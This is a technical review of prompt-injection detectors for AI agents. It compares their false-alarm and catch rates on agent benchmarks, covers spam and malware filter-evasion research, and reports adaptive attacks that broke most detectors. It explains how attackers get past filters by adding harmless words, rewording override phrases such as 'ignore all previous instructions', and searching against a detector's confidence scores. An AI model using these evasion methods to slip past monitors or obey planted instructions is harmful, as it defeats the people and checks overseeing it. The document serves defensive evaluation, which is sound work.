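| Detector | AgentDojo: harmless outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks stopped | AgentDojo: attacks caught | τ-bench: harmless outputs flagged | τ-bench: attacks caught | BIPIA: attacks caught |
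| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 46.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 4.4% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
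| ProtectAI, second version | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Washington University in St. Louis' *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* reports the first-place result, which comes from Mozilla AI's 2025 *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a comparison of nine detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables. A team that chose PIGuard for an agent because of that result would have a filter that, at the default threshold, stops three in five AgentDojo tasks even when there is no attack.

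The Horizon Labs detector did best on both agent benchmarks, with almost no false alarms. Like PIGuard, though, it did not do well on every dataset. It caught well under half of the BIPIA attacks and flagged 15% of the clean private contracts.

Liu counted the tasks that a detector would stop but did not run an agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo and found that a trained detector cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 61% to 32%. False alarms explain only part of that drop. Even a correct alarm can make a task impossible if the discarded output also contains information the agent needs.

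### What the 2.1% means

At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks, but it also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same test. Some of those harmless outputs scored very high, so a threshold high enough to let nearly all harmless outputs through would also miss most of the attacks.

That threshold depends on very few outputs. Liu's counts imply that the 585 harmless outputs in the test are 195 distinct ones, each counted three times because Liu used three attack templates. A 1% false-positive rate therefore allows only one or two distinct false alarms. Liu also tested a general language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a judge. It caught 55.3% of the attacks, but the 95% interval runs from 27% to 75% because a few high-scoring harmless outputs made the threshold unstable. Small differences between detectors in this column mean little, but the gap between 2% and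 82% is too large to be explained by an unstable threshold.

The 195 outputs also differ in kind from the attacked ones, because they come from calls that return nothing an outsider can write. Liu's figures allow a fairer comparison, between the other 144 outputs with and without an attack. PIGuard flagged 100 of all 339 clean outputs, including 39 of the 195, so it flagged 61 of the 144, or 42%. With attacks added, it flagged 73% of the 144. The second ProtectAI detector flagged 44% without an attack and 59% with one, so most of its correct alarms on AgentDojo would probably have occurred without the attack.

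### Which results carry over

Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of detector pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. The fifteen detectors form 105 pairs.

The correlation for attacks caught is 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, where 53 pairs of detectors are in the same order on both benchmarks and 52 are not. It is 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With only fifteen detectors, unrelated rankings often produce correlations as large as the last two, so those results are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

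False-positive rates carried over better between the agent benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.67. A detector's false-positive rate on prose did not predict its rate on agent tool outputs. The second ProtectAI detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs.

Some false alarms come from the format of the tool outputs. When Liu removed the YAML field names and left only the values, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% at the default threshold, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-alarm rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes are useful and easy to make, but they don't fix a detector that often fails to score attacks above harmless text. Without field names,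 PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

Liu's thresholds favour every detector because Liu chose them on the same harmless texts that the test used. In practice, an operator has to choose the threshold beforehand. NeuralTrust's *prompt guard oss small*, the documentation for another detector, warns that a threshold set for 1% false alarms on its own validation data does not guarantee that rate elsewhere. A threshold set high to avoid false alarms can also let attacks through. In a small test on three AgentDojo banking tasks, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) used Meta's Prompt Guard with a threshold of 0.9. The detector let all 26 outputs through, and the agent sent money to the attacker in all four runs in which it read the attack.

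### Training on the right form of text

PIGuard's training data are public, so Liu could check them for overlap with the tests. They contain 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. Liu's main results use only attacks from the test half, none of which appear in the training data. But the two halves share a generator and the same kinds of emails and tables, so PIGuard's 95.1% measures performance on material very similar to its training data.

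PIGuard's training data also contain 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. In τ-bench, where every attack sits in a product name, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with the nine it had not. Training on an attack's wording gave no visible advantage when the surrounding text was new. With only nine unfamiliar attacks, the comparison can rule out a large advantage but not a modest one.

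Horizon Labs' training data include five public collections of attacks planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched them for exact copies of BIPIA attacks, InjecAgent attacks and AgentDojo templates and found none, though such a search can miss paraphrases. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form, and that this resemblance matters more than whether they have seen the attacks before.

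The PIGuard comparison supports this conclusion better than the ranking does. Horizon Labs' detector is larger than PIGuard and reads 2,048 tokens at a time instead of 512, so training data are not the only difference. Some detectors also don't fit the conclusion. Prompt Guard 2 did well on both agent benchmarks, though its documentation mentions no training on agent data. Sheltron's *Prompt Guard 68M* is meant for agents and was trained on agent inputs, but it caught only a fifth of AgentDojo's attacks.

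A better test keeps the model the same and changes only the training examples. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) did this in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, using a logistic regression on the words of AgentDojo's tool outputs. When trained on the usual data, the classifier flagged 81% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. After they added harmless notices in the attack's format and clean versions of the attacked outputs to the training data, it flagged only 4%.

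They also tested the retrained filter on applications it had not trained on. It caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent when its threshold was set on harmless outputs from the old applications, and 87% when the threshold was set on harmless outputs from the new application. The fitted word weights were still useful in the new applications, and most of the loss came from the threshold, which an operator can correct without labelled attacks.

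### Holding out whole data sets

The makers of released detectors choose the training data, but Fomin controlled what each classifier was trained on by holding out one whole data set at a time. Six of the data sets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts. Ordinary cross-validation splits every data set between training and testing, so a classifier can label texts from these eleven correctly just by recognising which data set they came from.

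The fall in AUROC to 0.912 was for a classifier that read activations from Llama 3.1 8B. With the much smaller Qwen 3.5 2B, the AUROC fell further, from 0.998 to 0.829. These overall figures hide much larger changes on single data sets. When the training data included some of the Enron company's emails, the Llama-based classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of other Enron emails. When Fomin held out all the Enron emails, it flagged 17.4%. (The two tests used different samples of the emails.)

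A good result in ordinary cross-validation also doesn't show how a classifier will fail. The Llama-based and Qwen-based classifiers were both almost perfect in cross-validation, but with InjecAgent held out, the Llama-based one caught 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen-based one caught none. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples and removing the directions in the activations that identify a data set. They changed the overall held-out result by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

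Some of the loss may come from the labels. Fomin's attacks include plainly harmful requests as well as prompt injections, and a classifier trained mostly on one kind is unlikely to recognise the other. This explanation is weaker for the Enron result, because the emails are harmless under any definition and are the sort of text an office agent reads.

### Pattern rules on agent data

Liu's study includes no hand-weighted score. The nearest published test is Munirathinam's, which ran a pack of regular expressions on 2,108 tool responses from InjecAgent and caught 85.2% of the attacks. The pack did very well on attacks that contained an override phrase or tried to steal data, but it caught only 38.8% of those that asked for a harmful action in ordinary words. The test included no harmless tool responses, so it could not measure a false-positive rate.

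Munirathinam also ran the pack on 132 texts from AgentDojo. It caught 17 of 35 attacks and wrongly flagged 11 of 97 harmless texts (11.3%). The texts appear to be the attackers' goals and the users' requests, since AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, so this result doesn't measure performance on tool outputs either. The pack's false-positive rate also varies by dataset. It was 0.9% on NotInject but 31.8% on harmless requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks and harmless counterparts.

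An even simpler rule looks for the tag that surrounds AgentDojo's best-known attack. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, looked for this tag in the records of 1,220 agent actions. The tag appeared in the records of all 352 unsafe actions and 37.0% of the safe ones. The labels describe what the agent was about to do, not the text it had read, so many of these apparent false alarms contain a real attack. The rule's perfect recall isn't impressive, because a real attacker has no reason to use AgentDojo's tag.

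### What a hand-weighted score would have to match

To equal the best trained detector, a hand-weighted score would need to catch about 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, while flagging no more than 1% of harmless outputs. To beat the typical detector on AgentDojo, it would need to catch far fewer than 82% of the attacks.

A short list of override phrases, like the five patterns for contracts, should catch about 33% of the injected outputs in Liu's main test. This is a rough estimate inferred from the attacks, not a test result. The test uses three AgentDojo templates, each accounting for a third of the injected outputs, and one of them contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions. Harmless bank records and calendar entries rarely contain override phrases, so the false-positive rate would probably be close to zero. Nine of the fifteen trained detectors,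 including PIGuard and all three ProtectAI models, caught less than 33% at a 1% false-positive rate.

That would be a narrow success, since the list would miss two-thirds of the attacks and still be far behind Prompt Guard 2. Adding AgentDojo's tag as another pattern would raise recall to about 67%, but only because the rule writer had seen the test. Other attacks offer little for a pattern to match, such as some in BIPIA that ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these, and no other approach caught more than 39%.

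Rules and encoders should also fail differently when the inputs change. If no rule matches, a hand-weighted score is zero, so harmless outputs in an unfamiliar format pass, as do attacks in unfamiliar words. Lowering the threshold can't recover those attacks, because they have the same score as most harmless text. An encoder produces a score for any input, however unlike its training data, and that score can be high for a harmless password confirmation. A rule list will therefore probably miss attacks without interrupting ordinary tasks, while a trained detector may miss attacks, interrupt ordinary tasks, or both.

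Liu's search for exact attack text failed because of new line breaks. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar failure in detecting attacks planted in an agent's stored memories. Its classifier has fitted weights but uses features that people defined, such as how often the agent calls a particular memory tool. When that tool had a different name, those features were all zero and the classifier caught none of 38 successful attacks. After the researchers set it to treat the two names as equivalent, it caught 33.

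Rules can also fail by matching too much. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a rule engine that monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Its default rules were meant for servers, and an AI agent's normal activity triggered them, so it flagged every attack and every harmless session. A text rule that matches web addresses or account numbers could have the same problem in an agent that handles bills. Operators can check for this before installing a rule list by replaying their agent's tasks without attacks and counting the matches.

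## Spam and malware filters when the sender adapts

Liu replayed the same attacks against every detector, so those results can't show what happens when an attacker changes the text to evade the filter. Spammers and malware writers have done this for decades, and researchers have studied in detail how it affects weighted sums. A sender can lower the score Σ wᵢxᵢ by adding features with negative weights or removing features with positive ones. Using no negative weights rules out the first method, and spreading the weights evenly across features makes the second harder.

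### Adding harmless words

Many early spam filters used naive Bayes. In its simplest form, this method gives each word the weight

wᵢ = ln(share of spam containing word i / share of legitimate mail containing word i)

and adds up the weights of the words in a message. A word that appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail gets ln 20, or about 3.0. A word that appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail gets ln 0.1, or about −2.3. If a message contains the first word, a spammer can cancel about three-quarters of its points by adding the second.

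*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter. The spammer incurs a penalty for each change to a message and receives a gain for each spam message that gets through. The spammer finds the changes with the smallest total penalty that bring the score below the threshold, and makes them if that penalty is less than the gain. If every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer does best by adding the words with the most negative weights first.

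The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many of the spam messages each filter missed. The second filter accounts for the spammer's expected changes.

| Spammer's changes | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the anticipating filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94 | – |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Up to 200 added characters | 477 | 94 |
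| Up to 20 words swapped for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words to each spam message was enough to get all of them past a naive Bayes filter. A filter that anticipates such changes works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into each incoming message, and counts their probabilities towards classifying it as spam. This almost completely undid the effect of the added words, without any false alarms.

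The anticipating filter depends on an exact model of the spammer's behavior. The spammer in this model makes no more changes than necessary, so a disguised message lies just below the threshold, and undoing any one change would put it back above. The filter looks for messages with this property, so a spammer who added a few more harmless words than necessary would get through. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) calls the model's assumptions unrealistic, partly because they have the spammer knowing everything about the original filter but nothing about the adjustment.

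Lowd and Meek studied spammers who know less. They trained two filters, a naive Bayes and a logistic regression (which the paper calls a maximum entropy filter), on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, and tested them on 10,000 later ones. Both filters used about 290,000 features, mostly words. Lowd and Meek set the false positive rate at 10%, which is high, but part of it comes from users mislabelling messages.

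To make the weights comparable, each filter was rescaled so that the median caught spam message scored 1 point above the threshold. Adding harmless words whose weights total −1 is then enough to get half of the caught spam through. The most negative weight was −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in the logistic regression, so a single feature in the logistic regression could offset nearly two-thirds of the median message's margin. The logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when there was no attack, but this advantage came from very large weights on a few features.

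A spammer who can't see the filter's weights has to find another way to choose words that make a message look legitimate. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their mail with them. Common English words helped, but it took more than 800 of them. A better method was to compare public word counts with a public archive of spam and pick words much more common in ordinary writing than in spam.

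A spammer with an account behind the filter can do better still. The spammer starts with one message that passes and one that doesn't, then changes a word at a time until the verdict flips. This gives a message just on the spam side of the threshold. If adding a word gets this message through, that word must have a negative weight. A longer version of the search also ranks these good words by strength. The table shows how many words it took to get half of the caught spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

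| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public word counts (best collection for each filter) | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Test messages, any good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Test messages, strongest words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The logistic regression filter held up slightly better when attackers had to guess and much worse when they could query it. Keeping a filter's weights secret therefore protects it only while attackers can't query it. Another paper, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*, presents efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear filter to attack it.

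Two defences helped. Training the logistic regression with a stronger penalty on large weights made attackers add 60% to 100% more words, though it remained easier to beat than naive Bayes. Retraining on the altered spam worked better. Before retraining, spammers who could add up to 100 of the strongest words got 87% of previously caught spam past naive Bayes and 99.9% past the logistic regression. After retraining, both filters caught about as much spam as they had before the attack.

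However, the test after retraining apparently used the same word lists, which the spammer had compiled against the old filters. A real spammer would look for new words. When Dalvi and colleagues let their game run for many rounds, it never stabilized. Once spam was full of the good words, the retrained filter no longer treated them as harmless, so the spammer dropped them. The next filter was trained on little spam with those words and gave them negative weights again, so the spammer went back to them.

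### Scores that cannot fall

Adding text can't lower a score if every rule looks for the presence of something and no rule has negative points. More text may turn an xᵢ from 0 to 1, but it leaves the existing matches in place. Suppose a planted sentence scores 5 points and the attacker surrounds it with ten pages of recipes. The score is still at least 5, whereas naive Bayes would subtract something for nearly every ordinary word. (Text inserted in the middle of a phrase can break a match, but that amounts to removing the phrase.)

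People who design hand-weighted scores tend to list signs of attack and leave out signs of innocence, so an attacker often can't lower the score by adding words, even if nobody planned it that way. Deductions can easily remove this protection. The Instruction Boundary Violation Score deducts points for research settings and for length, and an attacker can earn both deductions by adding words. Dividing the score by the length of the text would also let an attacker lower it this way.

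Fitted models usually have negative weights, because evidence that a message is legitimate improves accuracy on past data. But a developer can forbid negative weights during fitting, as SpamAssassin's developers did for rules aimed at spam. Monotonicity, which here means that adding features to a message can never lower its suspicion score, therefore depends on whether the weights are positive or negative, regardless of whether a person or an algorithm sets them.

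In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) measured how much performance a malware detector loses when adding features to a program can't lower its score. Their detector uses boosted decision trees, and the constraint gives it the same protection against added features as a weighted sum with no negative weights. They had scan reports on 1.1 million programs and counted a program as malware if at least four antivirus products had flagged it.

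The constraint only helps if attackers can't cheaply remove features, so the researchers first went through the features of an earlier detector one type at a time:

- They kept the functions a program imports and the files it opens. Malware can easily import a function it never uses, but dropping one that it needs may break it.
- They dropped the internet addresses a program contacts, because an attacker can switch to another server.
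- They replaced separate features for each packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) with one that shows whether any packer was used. An attacker can swap packers easily but usually has a reason to use one.
- They reversed the features for digital signatures from trusted companies, so that a program gets a 1 if it lacks Microsoft's signature, for example.

The last change shows how a positive-only score can still count evidence that a file is harmless. Adding 2 points for a missing signature and raising the threshold by 2 has the same effect as deducting 2 points for a signature. The deduction is safe because malware writers can't forge the signature, whereas anyone can write that a text is for research.

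For each of five dates, the researchers trained the detectors on files scanned before that date and tested them on the files scanned next. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware with a 1.0% false positive rate, and an ordinary detector using all the features caught 74.6% with a 0.9% false positive rate. They call the difference of about 13 points the cost of security. Some of the difference comes from the monotonicity constraint and some from leaving out about half of the features, but the published results don't show how much each contributes.

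Running both detectors together and letting either raise an alarm removes most of that disadvantage. At a combined false positive rate of 1.1%, the pair caught 73% of malware. The monotonic detector caught 56% by itself, and an attacker can't hide any of those programs only by adding to them. An attacker might still hide the 17% that only the other detector caught.

The guarantee covers altered copies of malware that the detector already catches, not new malware. The monotonic detector trained in February 2014 caught 56.7% of the malware scanned immediately afterwards but only 32.7% of the malware scanned that June. The ordinary detector fell by a similar amount, from 69.3% to 44.8%. (Both also had fewer false alarms in June, which accounts for some of the drop.)

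Microsoft reports that attackers routinely add clean features to malware, and presents monotonic models as resistant to this. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies the idea to the log of what a program does while it runs. Each new line in the log can only raise the estimated probability of malware, so a program can't cancel an alarm by doing something harmless afterwards. A positive-only score that keeps a running total as an agent reads would have the same property.

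Rewording can still get past a filter whose rules only add points. The OWASP Core Rule Set for web firewalls scores this way, yet the program WAF-A-MoLE got many attacks past it by rewriting them so that rules no longer matched. Someone who plants instructions for an agent writes the whole instruction and can rephrase any of it, so removing listed phrases is probably a more serious threat to a phrase list than adding harmless text.

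### Why even weights resist removal

Suppose an attack matches five rules worth 10 points in total, and the filter's threshold is 5. The attacker knows each rule's points and suppresses the highest-scoring rules first. The table shows the remaining score.

| Rules suppressed | Points 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Points 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

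An attacker who can suppress two rules gets past the uneven weights but not the even ones. This holds for any number of rules. If n matching rules are worth W points in total, the k largest weights add up to at least kW/n, because the largest weights can't be below average. After the attacker suppresses them, the score is therefore at most

W(1 − k/n)

and it reaches that maximum only if all the weights are equal.

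This argument would apply even to someone who knew exactly which weights were best for unaltered attacks, so it doesn't depend on sampling error as the case for equal weights in admissions does.

The advantage of even weights depends on two assumptions. The first is that the original attack matches several rules. If it matches only the 5-point rule, the uneven weights can still flag it, but the even weights give it 2 points and let it pass. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch it, but then any single match would raise an alarm. The second assumption is that the attacker can avoid every rule equally easily. If the attacker can't avoid the 5-point rule, avoiding two of the others leaves at least 7 points with the uneven weights, compared with 6 with the even ones.

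The same reasoning can guide the fitting of weights. A linear SVM chooses its weights to minimise a loss over the training examples, which is positive for every example that it gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. Now suppose an adversary can alter the examples, with a total budget of c for the sum of all changes to all features. Changing feature j by one unit moves the score by |wⱼ|, so the most damaging plan is to spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that minimising the worst-case loss is then the same as minimising

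c · max|wⱼ| + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where yᵢ is 1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless example. The second term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered examples, and the first is a penalty on the largest weight. Reducing the largest weight means spreading the weight over more features, which makes the weights more even.

Their theorem also covers other ways of measuring a change, each with its own penalty. Measuring a change by its straight-line distance gives the penalty √Σwⱼ², which is close to what an ordinary SVM uses and protects against small shifts in many features at once, such as measurement noise. Measuring it by the largest change to any one feature gives Σ|wⱼ|, the ℓ1 penalty that Scano and colleagues used on firewall rules. The ℓ1 penalty produces conveniently short lists of rules, but it tends to concentrate the weight on a few of them, which helps an attacker who can avoid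 those few.

The theorem's assumptions only partly match filtering. It assumes that no linear rule separates the training examples perfectly, which is usually realistic. But it also assumes that all the examples share one budget, whereas every spammer has a separate budget for each message. The theorem is a good reason to penalise large weights, but it doesn't show how many altered attacks a filter will catch.

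### Capped weights on Android malware

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tested even weights on Drebin, an Android malware detector that checks apps without running them. Each feature records whether an app contains a particular item, such as a request for permission to send text messages, a call to a specific system function or a web address. A linear SVM gives each feature a weight.

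They trained a second SVM with upper and lower limits on every weight. They chose the limits by simulating attacks on versions with different values, looking for good resistance without much loss of ordinary accuracy. The dataset had 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. They trained on 30,000 apps at a time, kept the 10,000 most informative features, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

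In the hardest test, the attacker knows all the weights and changes the features with the largest weights first, removing those with positive weights and adding those with negative weights. The attacker can add permissions and other entries to the app's manifest (its declaration of what it needs) but can't remove them, because removing them would break the app.

| | Ordinary SVM | Capped SVM |
| --- | --- | --- |
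| Largest weight, ignoring sign | about 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Changes needed to cut recall to 60% at 1% FPR | 2 | 15 |

Demontis and colleagues describe this as about a tenfold improvement, though 15 against 2 is a factor of 7.5. Without an attack, the capped SVM caught only slightly less malware than the ordinary one. A third method, which averages 50 SVMs trained on random subsets of the apps and features, also produces fairly even weights, the largest being about 1. It had the best recall without an attack, over 96% at a 1% FPR.

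Making fifteen changes may be harder than it sounds. Removing a call to a system function can crash the app, and hiding one behind encryption can add other features that look suspicious. But the simulation changed the features directly and did not build working apps, so it can't show how many attackers would manage to make fifteen changes.

Besides spreading weight more evenly, the capped SVM had a tighter limit on negative weights than on positive ones, which Demontis and colleagues chose based on the simulations. Against the ordinary SVM, the attacker mostly added features, such as a rarely used permission that the SVM treated as a sign of a harmless app. Against the capped SVM, the attacker mostly had to remove features, which is harder. Some of the improvement therefore comes from giving less credit for harmless features, as a positive-only score does, but the experiment doesn't show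 how much.

An attacker who makes enough changes can beat any weights, because no set of weights can separate two inputs with identical features. Demontis and colleagues also simulated an attacker who doesn't know the weights and makes malware resemble harmless apps, feature by feature. This attacker needed more changes than one who knew the weights, but eventually the malware's features looked almost the same as those of harmless apps.

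This experiment supports spreading weight evenly across features, but not setting the weights by hand. The capped SVM still learned from 30,000 labelled apps which features to count and in which direction, and Demontis and colleagues didn't test weights chosen by a person. They also used simulated attacks to set the caps, and a similar cap had mixed results in Floris and colleagues' tests on web attacks.

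Someone with no data can still set equal weights by hand, which gives some of the same protection if typical attacks match many rules. The protection comes from redundancy, and in Drebin the weight could be spread over 10,000 features. A planted instruction may match a short list of override phrases only once, and an attacker who avoids that match brings the score to zero.

### The cost of changing each feature

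Evenly distributed weights are the natural choice when nobody knows which features are hardest to change. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a developer who does know could allow larger weights for those features, but they left this to future work because such features may be difficult to identify.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured these costs in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020). Digital lenders there base loan sizes partly on how people use their phones, and borrowers have learned to change their habits to get larger loans. The researchers built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it recorded.

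Their model predicts how far people will go. Suppose a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, such as one more call a week. If changing the behaviour by δ units costs the person αδ²/2, the net gain is βδ − αδ²/2, which is highest at

δ = β/α

People therefore game a feature more when its weight is larger or when it is easier to change. Gaming raises the score by β times δ, or β²/α, so doubling the weight quadruples the points gained.

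Gaming a score causes errors because some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. If everyone gamed it equally, all the scores would rise by the same amount, and the developer could subtract it. Filters are an extreme case because only attackers alter their texts.

To fit weights that allow for gaming, Björkegren and colleagues replaced each person's observed behaviour with the behaviour the model predicts once the rule is public, then chose the weights that gave the smallest squared errors on those predictions. This moves weight from behaviours that are easy to change towards those that are harder to change. If all behaviours are equally hard to change, the weights shrink together, much as in ridge regression.

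In a simulation with three behaviours, the most informative behaviour was also the easiest to change. The table gives each rule's mean squared error before and after people respond to it.

| Rule | Weight on the easiest behaviour | Error without gaming | Error with gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary regression | 3.04 | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Refitted once after gaming | 0.06 | 3.3 | 626 |
| Refitted three times | 0.17 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
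| Refitted 1,000 times | 0.49 | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Allows for costs | 0.50 | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Allows for costs, but with wrong estimates | 0.66 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Refitting eventually led to nearly the same weights, but only when each fit used data from all earlier rounds. With data from the latest round alone, the weight on the easiest behaviour kept switching between high and low, as the weights on good words did in the spam game. Estimates that doubled the costs and ignored links between behaviours still gave a far better rule than ordinary regression.

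The researchers chose this simulation to show how badly the usual methods can fail, so the size of the gap isn't typical. In the third column, the robust rule's error of 9.2 is hardly better than predicting the average for everyone, because the outcome has a variance of about 10. The rule is designed for people who game it and works poorly on those who don't. A filter that faces both simple and adaptive attackers would have the same problem if it were designed only for adaptive ones.

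In Kenya, the researchers measured how hard each behaviour was to change by paying randomly chosen people to change one at a time, for example to make more calls or receive fewer texts in a given week. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people. Texts, which cost little to send, were easier to change than calls. The variation in call length was harder to change than the average length.

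They then offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, say, a high earner, and told only some of them how the rule worked. This disclosure reduced the predictive performance of standard fitted rules by 23% on average, and of rules that allowed for how hard they were to game by about 8%. A public rule can therefore keep most of its accuracy if its weights reflect what people can change. These weights were again fitted, and the experiment didn't compare them with weights that experts had chosen with gaming in mind.

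A researcher could make the same kind of measurement for planted instructions by removing one feature at a time from working attacks and recording how often the agent still obeys. An attacker can probably reword "ignore all previous instructions" easily, while an instruction to send money has to identify an account somehow. But features that are hard to change don't always separate attacks from harmless inputs well. When Demontis and colleagues kept only manifest features, which attackers can't remove, the detector caught considerably less malware even when the malware hadn't been altered to evade it.

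## Adaptive attackers against prompt-injection detectors

Most published tests of prompt-injection detectors use a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who kept adapting to them. Four of the twelve were detectors that can screen what an agent reads: Prompt Guard, PIGuard, the second ProtectAI detector, and Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google.

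The automated attacks used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, each pairing a user's task with something the attacker wants the agent to do. A language model wrote a planted text, a program tried it on the defended agent, and the model used the result to write new versions, for up to 800 tries per scenario. The program received the agent's output and the detector's verdict and confidence score. A scenario counted as broken if any try made the agent do what the attacker wanted.

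| Detector | Broken by AgentDojo's fixed attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Broken by search (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Broken by search (GPT-5 Mini) | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| ProtectAI, second version | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

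With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search found a successful attack in at least 90% of the scenarios for three of the four detectors. Prompt Guard mainly made the search longer, raising the median number of tries in a successful search from 13 to 21.

With GPT-5 Mini, Prompt Guard made no difference, and the search appears to have done better against ProtectAI than against no detector. But the ProtectAI figures exclude some scenarios that were impossible to break because the detector had misclassified the attacker's target, a secret, as an attack and removed it.

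PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a detector. A detector that flags a lot of harmless text will also stop some attacks by accident. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether PIGuard would still resist the attacks at a threshold with an acceptable false positive rate. Liu's results suggest it would resist few of them, since it missed nearly all of AgentDojo's unaltered attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

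The same search also beat DataFilter, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained to delete planted instructions and pass on the rest of the text. In their paper, *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, at most 1.2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it. The team also hand-wrote attacks aimed at DataFilter, and none of those succeeded on AgentDojo. The automated search succeeded in 83% of scenarios, so testing with a few hand-written "adaptive" attacks can make a defense look much more secure than it is.

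Their table also shows Prompt Guard lowering attack success from 100% to 94%. These figures are identical to those of Nasr and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues thank a member of that team for supplying the search results, so this isn't a second confirmation of the result above.

### Human attackers and weaker feedback

People did even better than the program. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know whether a defence was running. Together, they solved every challenge, including 29 scenarios that the program also attempted. The program broke 69% of those. However, hundreds of people may have worked on a scenario, while the program had a single run.

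The contest's success rates per submission are hard to interpret. On one Slack task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard in place and 9.3% without it. The rate was higher with Prompt Guard for five of the six models. A filter that only blocks text shouldn't help an attack, so the difference is probably due to who took part and how much they had practised.

Someone who plants text on a web page usually can't see a detector's confidence score. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used six automated attacks that revised the planted text in response to the defended agent's behavior. The table shows average attack success on an agent running the small model Qwen3-4B.

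| Detector | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |

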